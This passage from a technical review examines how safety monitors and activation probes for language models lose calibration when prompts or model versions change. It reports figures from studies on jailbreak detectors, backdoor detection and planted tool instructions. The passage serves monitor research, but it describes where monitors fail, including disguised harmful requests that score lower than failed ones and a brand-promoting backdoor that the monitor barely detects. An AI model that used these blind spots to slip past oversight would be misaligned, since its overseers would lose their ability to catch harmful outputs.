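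The Bonferroni correction also requires a known number of checks, but a monitor in production has no planned end date. An operator who checks every hour and accepts one false alarm a year needs a significance level of about 0.01% per check. Sequential tests instead limit the chance of any false alarm over the whole run.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, calibrates a drift monitor on whole streams. The monitor applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to the scores of a safety classifier (guard model). Leong ran 50 streams without a shift, recorded the statistic's maximum in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those maxima. This accounts for repeated checks and overlapping windows, but only for streams of the length tested. About 3% of unchanged streams should then raise a false alarm. In tests on 200 unchanged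 streams for each of four classifiers, the false-alarm rate ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%. Part of that spread is expected, because the 97th percentile of 50 values depends on the two or three highest.

### Why larger windows flag harmless changes

Even a harmless difference becomes statistically significant in a large enough window, because sampling noise shrinks as the window grows. For example, the assistant with error rates of 5% on billing questions and 20% on technical questions has a total error rate of 6.5% when technical questions make up 10% of traffic. If their share rises to 12%, total error rises to 6.8%, an increase few operators would call harmful. A monitor tests at the 5% level whether the share of technical questions has changed, using a calibration set large enough that the old share is known almost exactly.

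| Prompts in the window | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 100 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 55% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% |

The early image experiments of Rabanser and colleagues show the same pattern. They altered test images from two standard datasets in known ways and ran each detector on samples of 10 to 10,000 images. Their best method detected 19% of the shifts from 10 images and 79% from 10,000. For slight rotations, translations and zooms, the rate rose from zero with 10 images to 63% with 500 and 93% with 10,000.

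The detectors also found a shift that the experimenters had not created, between the training and test sets of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni limit of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵). Researchers had assumed that both sets were random draws from one source. Many of the most unusual test images showed the digit 6. The training sixes lean slightly to the right and the test sixes are more open, but the shift did not harm the classifier.

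A smaller window would hide such differences, but it would also hide small harmful ones. Another option is to test whether a change exceeds a tolerance, so that extra data make the test more precise without making trivial changes count. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) includes a version with a tolerance and an exact version that looks for any change. The exact version was tested for false alarms on outputs that the same model produced with different random seeds. It raised none in 24 runs for nine of ten variants of Llama 3, and two (8%) for the tenth. A tolerance on how much behaviour changes differs from a tolerance on errors, unless the measured behaviour is itself the harm.

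*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) notes that large windows generally improve detection but also delay it, because they take longer to fill and then longer to process. A window of 10,000 prompts fills in about 15 minutes for a service that receives a million prompts a day, but takes seven weeks for an internal tool that receives 200.

### Attempts to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones

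Rabanser and colleagues also tried to judge whether a detected shift was harmful. They trained a second classifier to tell old images from new ones and selected the images it most confidently identified as new. After those images were labelled, the researchers compared the deployed model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the old data, and took a large drop as a sign of harm.

One test used photographs of 100 objects from many angles. The old data showed each object from 0° to 175° and the new data from 180° to 355°. The detectors found the shift, but the model remained accurate, so the method correctly classified the shift as harmless. With stronger rotations and distortions of MNIST digits, accuracy fell and the method classified the shift as harmful. The method needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than there were images, which would be 10 to 100 labels for 10,000 images.

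But those labels come from the least typical images, so they are a poor measure of average accuracy. Suppose 2% of an assistant's traffic is now in Swahili, and it gets half of those questions wrong. The method would select mostly Swahili prompts and give an error rate near 50%, while the overall error rate has risen by only about one percentage point. It could also miss errors on familiar inputs, such as outdated answers about a refund period. A random sample of the same size would estimate the overall error rate without this bias, but it would contain at most a couple of Swahili prompts.

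Nguyen and colleagues try to distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones without labels. Their statistic for distributional difference raised alarms on benign shifts in four datasets, including bank marketing and hospital readmissions. They therefore add a second statistic, which estimates how far the model's confidence has dropped, and raise an alarm only when both exceed their thresholds. Because the second condition can only remove alarms, it cannot make false alarms more frequent. However, if a shift makes the model wrong without lowering its confidence, the condition suppresses a correct alarm.

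Error-based detectors avoid the problem by monitoring the model's mistakes, but they need correct labels to arrive quickly. *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (Poenaru-Olaru et al., 2022) compared them with distribution-based detectors on three kinds of artificial data stream. One error-based method, ADWIN, looks for a change in the average of a sliding window of recent results. It detected every abrupt drift in the first batch that contained it and raised no false alarms. The distribution-based detectors that caught the drift in all ten runs flagged between 10% and 41% of drift-free batches. These rates are rough because each stream had only two drift-free batches, so 10% means two false alarms in 20 batches.

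With very gradual drifts, taking 10,000 samples or more to complete, the error-based detectors' false-positive rate rose to as much as 100%. This is odd, because the speed of a drift should not affect the data that come before it. The experiment may have counted some batches as drift-free after the drift had begun, in which case some of the "false" alarms were early detections.

### From simulated shifts to real traffic

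Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues also tested two real datasets with a known date of change, and the results were much less orderly. In Australian electricity data, a market reform changed the trading pattern on 2 May 1997. ADWIN again raised no false alarms, but most of the other methods, both error-based and distribution-based, flagged every week before the reform. In airline data, the detectors learned normal traffic from a Monday and a Tuesday, and the drift began on Friday. Nearly all of them also flagged Wednesday and Thursday. Those alarms count as false only because the researchers labelled the two days drift-free. Wednesday's flights may differ from Monday's, so some of the alarms may have been benign-shift alarms.

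The artificial data was also a poor guide to what makes drift hard to detect. In the simulated streams, nearly all the distribution-based detectors began missing drifts once one class was twice as common as the other. In the electricity data, detectors of both kinds found the drift even though one class in that batch was about six times as common as the other.

The simulations also sample prompts differently from real deployments. Singh drew each batch independently, and the matched bootstrap treats every vector as a separate draw, but real prompts arrive in conversations. If the latest 100 prompts come from ten conversations of ten prompts each, with a correlation of 0.2 between prompts in the same conversation, the variance of their average is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large. The 100 prompts then contain only as much information as 36 independent ones. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's monitor,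 production noise would rise from 0.012 to 0.030, and even the matched threshold would flag nearly every unchanged window. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that real streams may violate their assumption of independent draws and suggest resampling whole blocks of consecutive data instead.

A test that works well on artificial data can still have the wrong false-alarm rate on text. *ASK-NN* (2026) reports that the original version of its test could deviate from its nominal false-alarm rate on embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning) of real abstracts, and needed careful calibration. Leong found that false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent under a production system's mixed traffic unless the operator recalibrated on representative traffic. Leong's monitor found 86.8% of shifts without a false alarm on the matching unshifted stream, but most shifts replaced harmless prompts with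 harmful ones, which makes this result easier to achieve than it looks. Leong notes that it measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy.

Simulations also don't show how often each kind of shift occurs, which affects how likely an alarm is to indicate harm. A hypothetical monitor checks traffic once a week, detects every real shift and has a 5% false-alarm rate in quiet weeks. In a year with ten benign shifts and one harmful one, it raises about 13 alarms, one of which indicates harm. If one shift is benign and ten are harmful, ten of the roughly 13 alarms indicate harm, even though the detector's measured error rates are the same.

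## Experiments on language models: thresholds set on one kind of prompt and used on another

A researcher can test a threshold on real text by setting it on one collection of prompts and applying it to another, keeping the language model the same. If the alarm rate then changes by more than chance would explain, the difference in prompts must be the cause. Tehabsim and colleagues ran this test with five detectors and four open chat models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, each with seven or eight billion parameters).

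Four of the detectors use the model's internals. MTK keeps a bank of 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half malicious, and counts at each layer how many malicious ones lie closer to the incoming prompt than its nearest harmless ones. GradSafe computes how training on the prompt would change the model's weights and compares the result with that for known unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the activations. The fourth detector is a linear probe trained on MTK's reference prompts. The fifth, a baseline, uses only the text and measures its perplexity, which is how improbable the text is according to a language model.

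Tehabsim and colleagues set each threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts, using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They applied it to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, both of which contain messages users sent to chatbots. With Llama-2, MTK's false-positive rate stayed close to 5% on Dolly prompts held back from calibration but was 23.6% on ToxicChat. The ToxicChat rate was 11.6% with Llama-3, 25.2% with Vicuna and 27.2% with Mistral.

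On WildChat, 19 of the 20 detector-model pairs flagged more than 5% of prompts. One of these, HiddenDetect on Llama-3, flagged 26 prompts when 25 would have met the target. The only pair below 5% was HiddenDetect on Mistral, at 1.6%, but with its Dolly threshold it also caught only 3.7% of attacks.

### Why the kind of prompt is the likely cause

The measured rate could exceed 5% by chance even if Dolly and ToxicChat prompts were interchangeable. The 200 calibration prompts might happen to score low, which would make the threshold too low, and the 500 test prompts might happen to score high. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that these chance variations together would push the measured rate above about 9% only one time in twenty. HiddenDetect's 7.8% on Llama-2 could therefore be due to chance. But 16 of the 20 pairings exceeded 9% on ToxicChat, where chance alone would produce about one.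 The pairings are not independent because they share test prompts, but most remained above the bound after a correction for multiple comparisons.

The difference in calibration set size cannot explain the gap in false-positive rates. The ToxicChat calibration set had about 1,000 prompts and the Dolly set only 200, but when Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on ToxicChat subsets as small as the Dolly set, the false-positive rate was still lower than with the Dolly threshold.

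A third explanation applies to MTK and the linear probe. Of the 800 harmless prompts in MTK's reference bank, 300 come from Dolly, and the linear probe was trained on the same bank. The researchers removed these exact prompts from the calibration set, but both detectors had already learned Dolly's style as an example of harmless text. Dolly prompts therefore score lower than real users' prompts, so a threshold set on Dolly is too low. This probably contributes to the high rates, but it can't fully explain them, because perplexity, which does not use the reference bank, also flagged between 12.2% and 17.4% of harmless ToxicChat prompts.

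Real-user collections may also contain prompts that should be flagged. WildChat's "harmless" labels come from an automatic process, and some are probably wrong. When Tehabsim and colleagues removed WildChat prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak, the rates hardly changed. Thresholds set on either real-user collection worked better on the other than Dolly thresholds did, although neither carried over exactly. This suggests that an operator without traffic of its own would do better to calibrate on another service's users than on curated instructions.

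### What recalibration restored, and what it cost

Tehabsim and colleagues then set the thresholds again, using ToxicChat prompts kept separate from the test prompts. The table gives the results for Llama-2. Detection is the average share of attack prompts caught across twelve jailbreak families.

| Detector | False positives, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | False positives, ToxicChat threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold |
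|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 4.4% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 4.4% | 48.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 34.3% | 6.0% | 25.2% |

Recalibration returned false positives to roughly 5%, as intended, but detection fell because the attack prompts were the same in both tests. In the earlier bell-curve example, the scores of attacks and harmless prompts rose together, so moving the threshold restored both rates. Here only the harmless scores were higher, so every attack that scored between the old threshold and the new one now went undetected. The linear probe lost 25 percentage points of detection. It had reached 95.4% only by flagging a fifth of real users' harmless prompts, so an operator limited to 5% false positives could not have achieved that rate.

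The effect of recalibration on detection varied a great deal between models. GradSafe's Dolly threshold flagged 30.4% of harmless ToxicChat prompts on Mistral, and recalibration cut its detection from 75.4% to 35.0%. HiddenDetect's Dolly threshold on Mistral had flagged only 2.6% of ToxicChat prompts, so recalibration lowered the threshold and detection rose from 3.7% to 9.4%.

Detection rates also varied widely between families of attack, which the averages don't show. With its ToxicChat threshold, MTK on Llama-2 caught 96.3% of one family and 3.4% of another. At a stricter budget of 1%, no detector that reads internals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. MTK on Llama-3 had the highest average AUROC, 0.962, but caught only 17.4%.

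An operator who finds such a gap might try to improve the detector's scores rather than only adjust its threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with examples resembling one poorly detected family, then refitted the detector and reset the threshold. On Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of the targeted family fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and average detection of the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. An operator who changes the reference data therefore needs to retest the monitor on every kind of attack it is supposed to catch, whereas changing only the threshold moves the monitor to another point on a trade-off the operator can already measure.

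### A statistic that depends on the task

Users can also change what they ask a model to do. Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, describe a monitor based on speculative decoding, a common way of making language models faster. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them and keeps those it accepts. If the draft model gives token x a probability of q(x) and the large model gives it p(x), the chance that the large model accepts a proposed token is

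α = Σₓ min(p(x), q(x))

If the draft model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, while the large model gives each 0.5, the chance of acceptance is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The monitor records the share of proposals accepted in each response and compares it with the usual share. It is meant to detect backdoors. An uncompromised draft model does not predict the hidden behaviour, so the large model rejects its proposals more often.

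Wen and colleagues measured the acceptance rate on four kinds of normal prompt. The average ranged from about 0.68 on news summaries to 0.83 on school mathematics, with chat and code in between. They attribute the difference to predictability, because a mathematical solution leaves few plausible next tokens, while a summary can continue in many ways. A backdoor still reduced acceptance far below normal on all four kinds. The AUROC was 1.000 on mathematics, 0.979 on chat, 0.965 on code and 0.874 on summaries, and 0.969 when they pooled all four.

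These results support recalibration more clearly than those on jailbreak detectors do, because the signal is strong in each kind of work and mainly the baseline changes from one kind to another. Wen and colleagues recommend setting thresholds on recent, representative traffic. Their figures do not show how many false positives a threshold set on mathematics would produce on summaries, which depends on how widely individual scores vary.

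As in the earlier simulations, a larger window makes a monitor more sensitive to such a change. Suppose that scores for single responses have a standard deviation of 0.15, so the gap between mathematics and summaries is one standard deviation. The average of 100 independent responses then has a standard deviation of 0.015. The same gap is now ten standard deviations, and nearly every window of summaries would trigger an alarm. Wen and colleagues suggest running windows of different sizes, up to 100 responses, alongside the check on single responses. Each window size needs its own threshold, and the largest will be the first to need recalibrating when the mix of work changes.

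### An unplanned shift in an agent benchmark

Gao found an excess of false alarms without deliberately changing the kind of prompt. The monitored model, Qwen2.5-7B, was an agent that completed tasks by calling software tools. In the benchmark AgentDojo, some tool results contain planted instructions, and the monitor had to predict from the agent's activations whether the agent would follow them. Gao ran each case up to ten times and counted a false alarm if the monitor's score crossed the threshold in any run where the agent behaved safely.

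The threshold was meant to keep false alarms below 10% with 95% confidence. With 100 calibration cases, this meant setting it at the fifth-highest score, which should flag only about 5% (5/101) of new cases from the same distribution, or three or four of the 75 test cases. The activation monitor raised 14 false alarms (18.7%), and a monitor that combined activations with the visible text raised 15 (20.0%). Gao calculates that the probability of 14 or more would be 0.17% if calibration and test cases came from one distribution. The two sets came from the same benchmark and involved the same agent, but contained different user tasks.

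A monitor that read only the text also raised 15 false alarms, so the problem is not specific to activations. The sample is small, so the 95% interval around 18.7% is wide, from 10.6% to 29.3%. The result also depends on what counts as a case. When Gao used only one run per case and reset the thresholds to match, the text monitor flagged 3 of 34 cases and the combined monitor flagged 4 of 34, both close to the 10% target.

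Other thresholds in Gao's study stayed within their target false-alarm rates on new prompts. A 10% threshold for recognising high-stakes requests flagged 2.0% of the other requests, and a 10% threshold for predicting refusals flagged 8.7% of the requests that the model answered. On AgentDojo, the activation monitor's stricter 5% threshold raised no false alarms, but it may be of little use because it caught only 2 of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed a planted instruction.

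### Long prompts and short prompts

Length can cause a more serious failure. Kramár and colleagues used probes to detect cyberattack requests. They set the probes' thresholds on short prompts, then tested the probes on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, which they built by attaching whole code repositories to short requests. The table shows five of the probes, and its short harmless prompts are ordinary coding requests.

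| How the probe combines token scores | Harmless flagged, short | Harmless flagged, long | Attacks missed, short | Attacks missed, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Weighted average | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Sum of 20 token maxima | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Weighted average, trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |

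The first three probes have similar error rates on short prompts but make opposite errors on long ones. The averages can miss a short harmful passage because the other tokens dilute it, as in the earlier example of 20 harmful tokens. A maximum can raise false alarms because every additional harmless token is another chance of a high score. If each token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, the chance that at least one does is 0.1% in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59% in one of 900,000.

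A separate threshold for long prompts might make the probe based on maxima usable. It missed no long attacks, so an operator could raise the threshold to flag fewer harmless prompts until the probe began to miss some attacks. The plain average is less promising because it barely distinguished the two groups, flagging 0.9% of long attacks and 0.5% of long harmless prompts at its threshold. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but could also flag many more harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues instead changed how the probe combines token scores or trained it on long prompts. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

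One shift in the same study did little damage. The ordinary traffic used to choose the thresholds contained no coding requests, while the ordinary short prompts in the test were all coding requests. Every probe flagged fewer than 2% of them. The thresholds were cautious because the researchers gave false positives on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. An operator who sets thresholds this cautiously can tolerate more change before recalibrating, but will miss more attacks.

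### Separating a bad threshold from a bad ranking

When a monitor performs worse on new prompts, the threshold may be in the wrong place, or the scores may no longer separate bad inputs from harmless ones. Recalibration can correct only the first problem. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the two problems separately in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*. They trained a classifier to recognise harmful intent from attention patterns inside Llama-3.1-8B. Then they tested it on paraphrases, translations and WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful prompts written to evade safety training and harmless prompts that resemble them.

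Their main measure was F1, which combines precision P, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, with recall R, the share of harmful prompts that the monitor flags:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

They compared F1 at the original threshold with F1 at a threshold reset on labelled examples of the new prompts.

| Test prompts | AUROC | F1, original threshold | F1, reset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 0.985 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
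| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.559 | 0.664 |
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| French translations | 0.778 | 0.688 | 0.749 |
| Chinese translations | 0.802 | 0.731 | 0.719 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that thresholds fail before rankings do, but their figures support this only modestly. F1 fell by 0.366 on WildJailbreak, and resetting the threshold recovered 0.105 of that. On paraphrases it recovered 0.035 of a 0.191 drop, and on Chinese translations the reset threshold did slightly worse than the old one. The remaining loss comes partly from poorer ranking and partly from the mix of prompts, since F1 falls when harmful prompts become rarer even if the monitor treats each prompt as before. When they reweighted the data so that harmful and harmless prompts were equally common, a threshold carried over from the training source came within 0.006 of the best possible F1 on WildJailbreak.

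Another of their tests is closer to what an operator would do. They set a threshold from the scores of harmless prompts alone, as Tehabsim and colleagues did, and applied it to WildJailbreak. It caught 3% of harmful prompts, while an ideal threshold for the same data caught 25%. The original threshold was too high, unlike the Dolly thresholds, which were too low. Recalibration would help, but even the ideal threshold misses three-quarters of the harmful prompts.

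### What the model does with the prompts

The experiments on false positives measure the monitor's decisions and provide little evidence about the quality of the model's answers. Llama-2 may have answered the harmless ToxicChat prompts as well as the Dolly prompts, or worse. Either way, the 23.6% false-positive rate shows that MTK's threshold no longer fitted the traffic. Testing whether the additional flags also pointed to worse answers would require grading random samples of answers from both collections and comparing the error rates of answers to flagged and unflagged prompts.

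Tehabsim and colleagues also do not treat a detected attack as a prevented harm, because the automated graders they used to identify harmful answers were unreliable. In a manual check of 40 answers that one grader had marked harmful, only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

SpecGuard's acceptance rate comes from the model's output, but it measures agreement between two models, which can agree on a wrong answer. In one test, Wen and colleagues planted a backdoor that made the model promote a brand in otherwise ordinary replies. The acceptance rate hardly changed, and the AUROC was 0.57, little better than guessing.

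Luo and colleagues did record what the model wrote. They took 100 harmful requests in plain form and in a disguised form meant to get past safety training. The disguise raised the share of harmful answers from 5% to 27% but lowered the monitor's scores for harmful requests. The 27 disguised requests that succeeded tended to score lower than the 73 that failed, with an AUROC of 0.22 for picking out the successful ones (0.5 is chance). A threshold set for 5% false positives blocked 42.5% of the attempts that would have failed anyway and only 14.8% of those that would have succeeded.

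There were only 27 successes, and a second automated judge classified 14 of them as harmful, but the AUROC was the same with either judge. A classifier trained on the model's answers, using the same internal features, reached 0.93. The features therefore contained information about what the model would do that a score trained to recognise harmful prompts did not extract.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, compared harm monitors with models' own refusals. They rewrote harmful and harmless prompts in several ways and gave them to 15 models. They set each monitor's threshold to flag exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused, so that both had the same false-positive rate. At that rate, the models refused 32% of the harmful prompts, while monitors that read activations just before the reply caught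 44%.

Part of this advantage arose because the researchers counted refusals by searching replies for stock phrases, so some of the additional catches were cases in which the model had hedged or declined in other words. The scores also tracked each model's decision to refuse, so they provide little independent warning when the model complies with a disguised request. Scores read earlier, at the end of the user's request, were largely independent of that decision but caught fewer harmful prompts than the refusals did. Mishra and colleagues matched the false-positive rates on the test prompts themselves, so their 44% also excludes the additional loss from using an older threshold.

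A shift in the late scores may indicate that the model has begun to refuse more or fewer requests. An operator could test this directly by counting refusals in a sample of replies. Neither the scores nor the count would show whether the model still answers ordinary questions correctly.

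## Experiments on language models: the model is updated and the threshold is not

Operators also update the models they monitor. A developer releases a new version, or a company fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on its own data, while the probe and its threshold stay as they were. The same prompt then produces different activations, so the probe's scores can change even when users' prompts have not.

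Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how far a threshold ends up from its target when the model is updated and the threshold is not. They used 16 public updates of open models with up to nine billion parameters. For each update, they trained a probe on the old model, set a threshold, and ran the same prompts through both the old and new models. They tested two of the updates on two collections of prompts and the other 14 on one each, for a total of 18 test cells.

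### What stayed fixed, and what counts as damage

The probe detects harmful requests. Shire and Kim average a prompt's activations at one layer over its tokens. Writing hᵢ for that average in dimension i, and mᵢ and dᵢ for the mean and standard deviation of hᵢ over the training prompts, the score is

s = b + Σᵢ wᵢ · (hᵢ − mᵢ)/dᵢ

where the weights wᵢ and the constant b come from training on labelled prompts, half of them harmful. They chose the layer where the probe ranked held-out prompts best on the old model.

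The threshold is the lowest score that at most 1% of the harmless calibration prompts reach. With 1,000 calibration prompts that is about the tenth-highest score, which depends heavily on which prompts happen to be in the set. Shire and Kim therefore divided the harmless prompts between calibration and testing 1,000 times and averaged the results. After the update they kept the weights, means, standard deviations and threshold, and computed

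r = (false-positive rate after the update) / (false-positive rate before it)

A cell counts as damaged if r is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In a control experiment with one unchanged model on two types of graphics processor, r stayed within 0.3% of 1 at every layer.

"Damage" here refers only to the monitor's operating point. Shire and Kim did not measure whether the new models answer better or worse than the old ones. Seven of the 16 updates turn a base model, which continues text, into one that follows instructions, and developers release such updates as improvements. A model can also get worse while its monitor still works. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous study of compressed models, *Frozen Input-Harm Probes Under Compression* (2026), which found that a harm probe keeping its AUROC does not guarantee that the model still refuses harmful requests.

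### False positives changed and the ranking did not

The table gives seven of the 18 cells. The first four use prompts from the safety dataset Aegis 2.0, and the other three use WildGuardMix.

| Update | r | Detection before | Detection after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
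| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1% | 42.7% | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first instruction-tuned version | 5.9 | 71.0% | 89.8% | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last stage of instruction tuning | 1.06 | 83.1% | 83.5% | 0.986 | 0.986 |

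Shire and Kim ran the experiment in two phases of nine cells each. In the first phase, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight cells. In the second, it at least doubled in two cells and fell by more than half in another. The largest increase was in the Mistral base model, from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The 17.4 in the table is an average of 1,000 ratios, so it differs from the ratio of those two rates.) Yet AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any cell.

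The result resembles the earlier bell-curve table, where all scores rose together. If the scores follow bell curves and their spread did not change, the Mistral figures correspond to a rise of about 1.3 standard deviations for harmless prompts and 1.1 for harmful ones.

Detection rose in all ten cells where false positives at least doubled, but this is not an improvement in the probe, since a lower threshold on the old model would also have raised detection. When Mistral-7B-Instruct was updated from v0.1 to v0.2, the scores moved the other way. False positives fell to about an eighteenth of their former rate, and detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. This is only one cell, so it cannot show how often updates have this effect.

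The number of damaged cells also depends on the target false-positive rate. With the threshold set for 5%, r was at least 2 in five cells and at most 0.5 in one. Five other cells were damaged at the 1% target but not at 5%, because the same shift is a smaller multiple of a larger rate. Their ratios fell from between 2.1 and 3.2 to between 1.6 and 1.8. A looser target is not necessarily safer, though. Shire and Kim also tested whether the updated model missed its target by more than the old model, which missed it through sampling noise. Of the seven Aegis updates, this test detected damage in two at the 1% target and six at 5%. Shire and Kim do not know why the two tests disagree.

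An average false-positive rate also does not describe every kind of harmless prompt. The XSTest test set includes 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. When Phi-3-mini became Phi-3.5-mini, false positives on ordinary test prompts rose by only 17%, but the probe flagged these prompts 2.2 times as often. After the Mistral base update, a probe at one middle layer flagged 48.0% of them, up from 5.3%.

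### Why eight of nine and two of nine are not comparable

The first phase consists of six updates from base to instruct models and one new version of a base model. Eight of the nine updates in the second phase start from models that already follow instructions. The phases differ in other respects too, so their results do not establish that turning a base model into an assistant moves a threshold more than later updates do.

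In the first phase, Shire and Kim gave every model plain text. In the second phase, they gave instruct models the chat template these models normally receive, which marks where the user's message begins and ends. They also averaged activations over the user's message alone and used only WildGuardMix. Three of the second phase's updates changed the template or the default instructions along with the weights, including both updates after which false positives doubled.

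The same update can raise or lower false positives depending on which activations the detector uses. Shire and Kim found that the update from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more than doubled false positives when they averaged activations over the user's message, but cut them by half when they used the activation at the last position of the templated prompt. With the last-position activation, false positives did not double or more in any second-phase cell, and they fell by half or more in three. Some of these cells also used different layers, so the position of the activation may not be the only cause.

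*The Base Case* (2026), an anonymous study that Shire and Kim summarise, offers some support for the tempting conclusion. It held a 5% threshold fixed across successive training stages of two models. The rankings held up, but the threshold drifted. Updates to an already instruction-tuned model moved it less than updates to the base model did.

Shire and Kim ran a smaller experiment that isolates the effect of the training data. They fine-tuned the Mistral base model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. After 25 training steps on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, the false-positive rate was off target by a factor of about 1.6 (geometric mean over layers). After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety-training dataset, the factor was about 10. At 100 steps, the factors were about 1.4 and 4.6. Shire and Kim plausibly suggest that safety training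 moves even harmless prompts towards the side of the activation space that the probe classifies as harmful. They did only one training run per dataset. A second safety dataset gave similar results, but its conversations contained some of the test prompts.

Shire and Kim predicted that the gap between PKU-SafeRLHF and Alpaca would appear at every length of training, and it did. They also predicted that damage would grow with training, but it was greatest after 25 steps. The study separates these predictions from patterns found afterwards, which are weaker evidence. The counts of damaged cells are among those later patterns, because Shire and Kim set the limits of 2 and 0.5 after seeing the first scores. They chose the second-phase updates by a rule written in advance, but no surviving rule explains how they chose the first-phase ones.

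"Registered" here means a dated entry in the researchers' private repository, not in a public registry. Of the 107 registered predictions, 69 were correct, and by the researchers' own count, 17 of those 69 were mathematical identities or routine checks.

### Updates that do spoil the ranking

An earlier study, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), found much larger changes in ranking. Duan trained probes on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then tested the unchanged probes at six layers under twelve kinds of model update.

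Duan set three criteria before the full run, all based on AUROC. A probe was eligible for the comparison if its AUROC was at least 0.75 on the old model. An update caused a "big drop" if the probe's AUROC fell by 0.05 or more, and an "operational failure" if the AUROC ended below 0.70.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, by method | 1.9% | 0% |
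| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| LoRA on a quantised model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. It is meant to preserve the model's outputs, which may be why it leaves the activations nearly unchanged. Fine-tuning has no such constraint. The results also varied by probe, with big drops in 57% of cells for the personal-information probe and 8% for the refusal probe. That comparison is not quite even, because two of the seven fine-tuning conditions specifically retrained the models' handling of personal information.

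Duan also reports that the harmfulness probe's detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points, although the median AUROC fell by only 0.024. Duan does not report how many harmless prompts the old threshold would flag after an update. Shire and Kim measured this, and none of their 18 cells is stale by Duan's criteria.

The losses in ranking performance after an update differ between the two studies. Across Shire and Kim's nine LoRA runs, the median change in AUROC was about −0.009, a quarter of Duan's figure, and Shire and Kim say they cannot explain the difference. Layer choice may contribute, because their main results come from the layer where each probe worked best, while Duan's figures pool six fixed layers. At other layers, Shire and Kim saw AUROC fall by as much as 0.106 after public updates.

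*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) also reports that base-model probes kept their ranking. Tsatsos trained a probe on each of four base models and applied it to two successors, one instruction-tuned and one distilled from the written reasoning of a stronger model. The direction in activation space from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt rotated by 17° to 35° between the base models and their successors. If rotation by an angle θ were the only change, a probe on a distilled model would keep cos θ of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts, or 82% to 86%. It kept 88% to 98%, and on the XSTest prompts AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

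Tsatsos concludes that such probes are reusable, which is fair for ranking but not for a threshold. The probes flagged between 29% and 42% of a separate collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The update alone cannot explain those rates, because the probes used a default cut-off rather than one set for a target rate, and they partly respond to alarming words. Even so, the rates show that an operator would have to set a threshold before using the probe.

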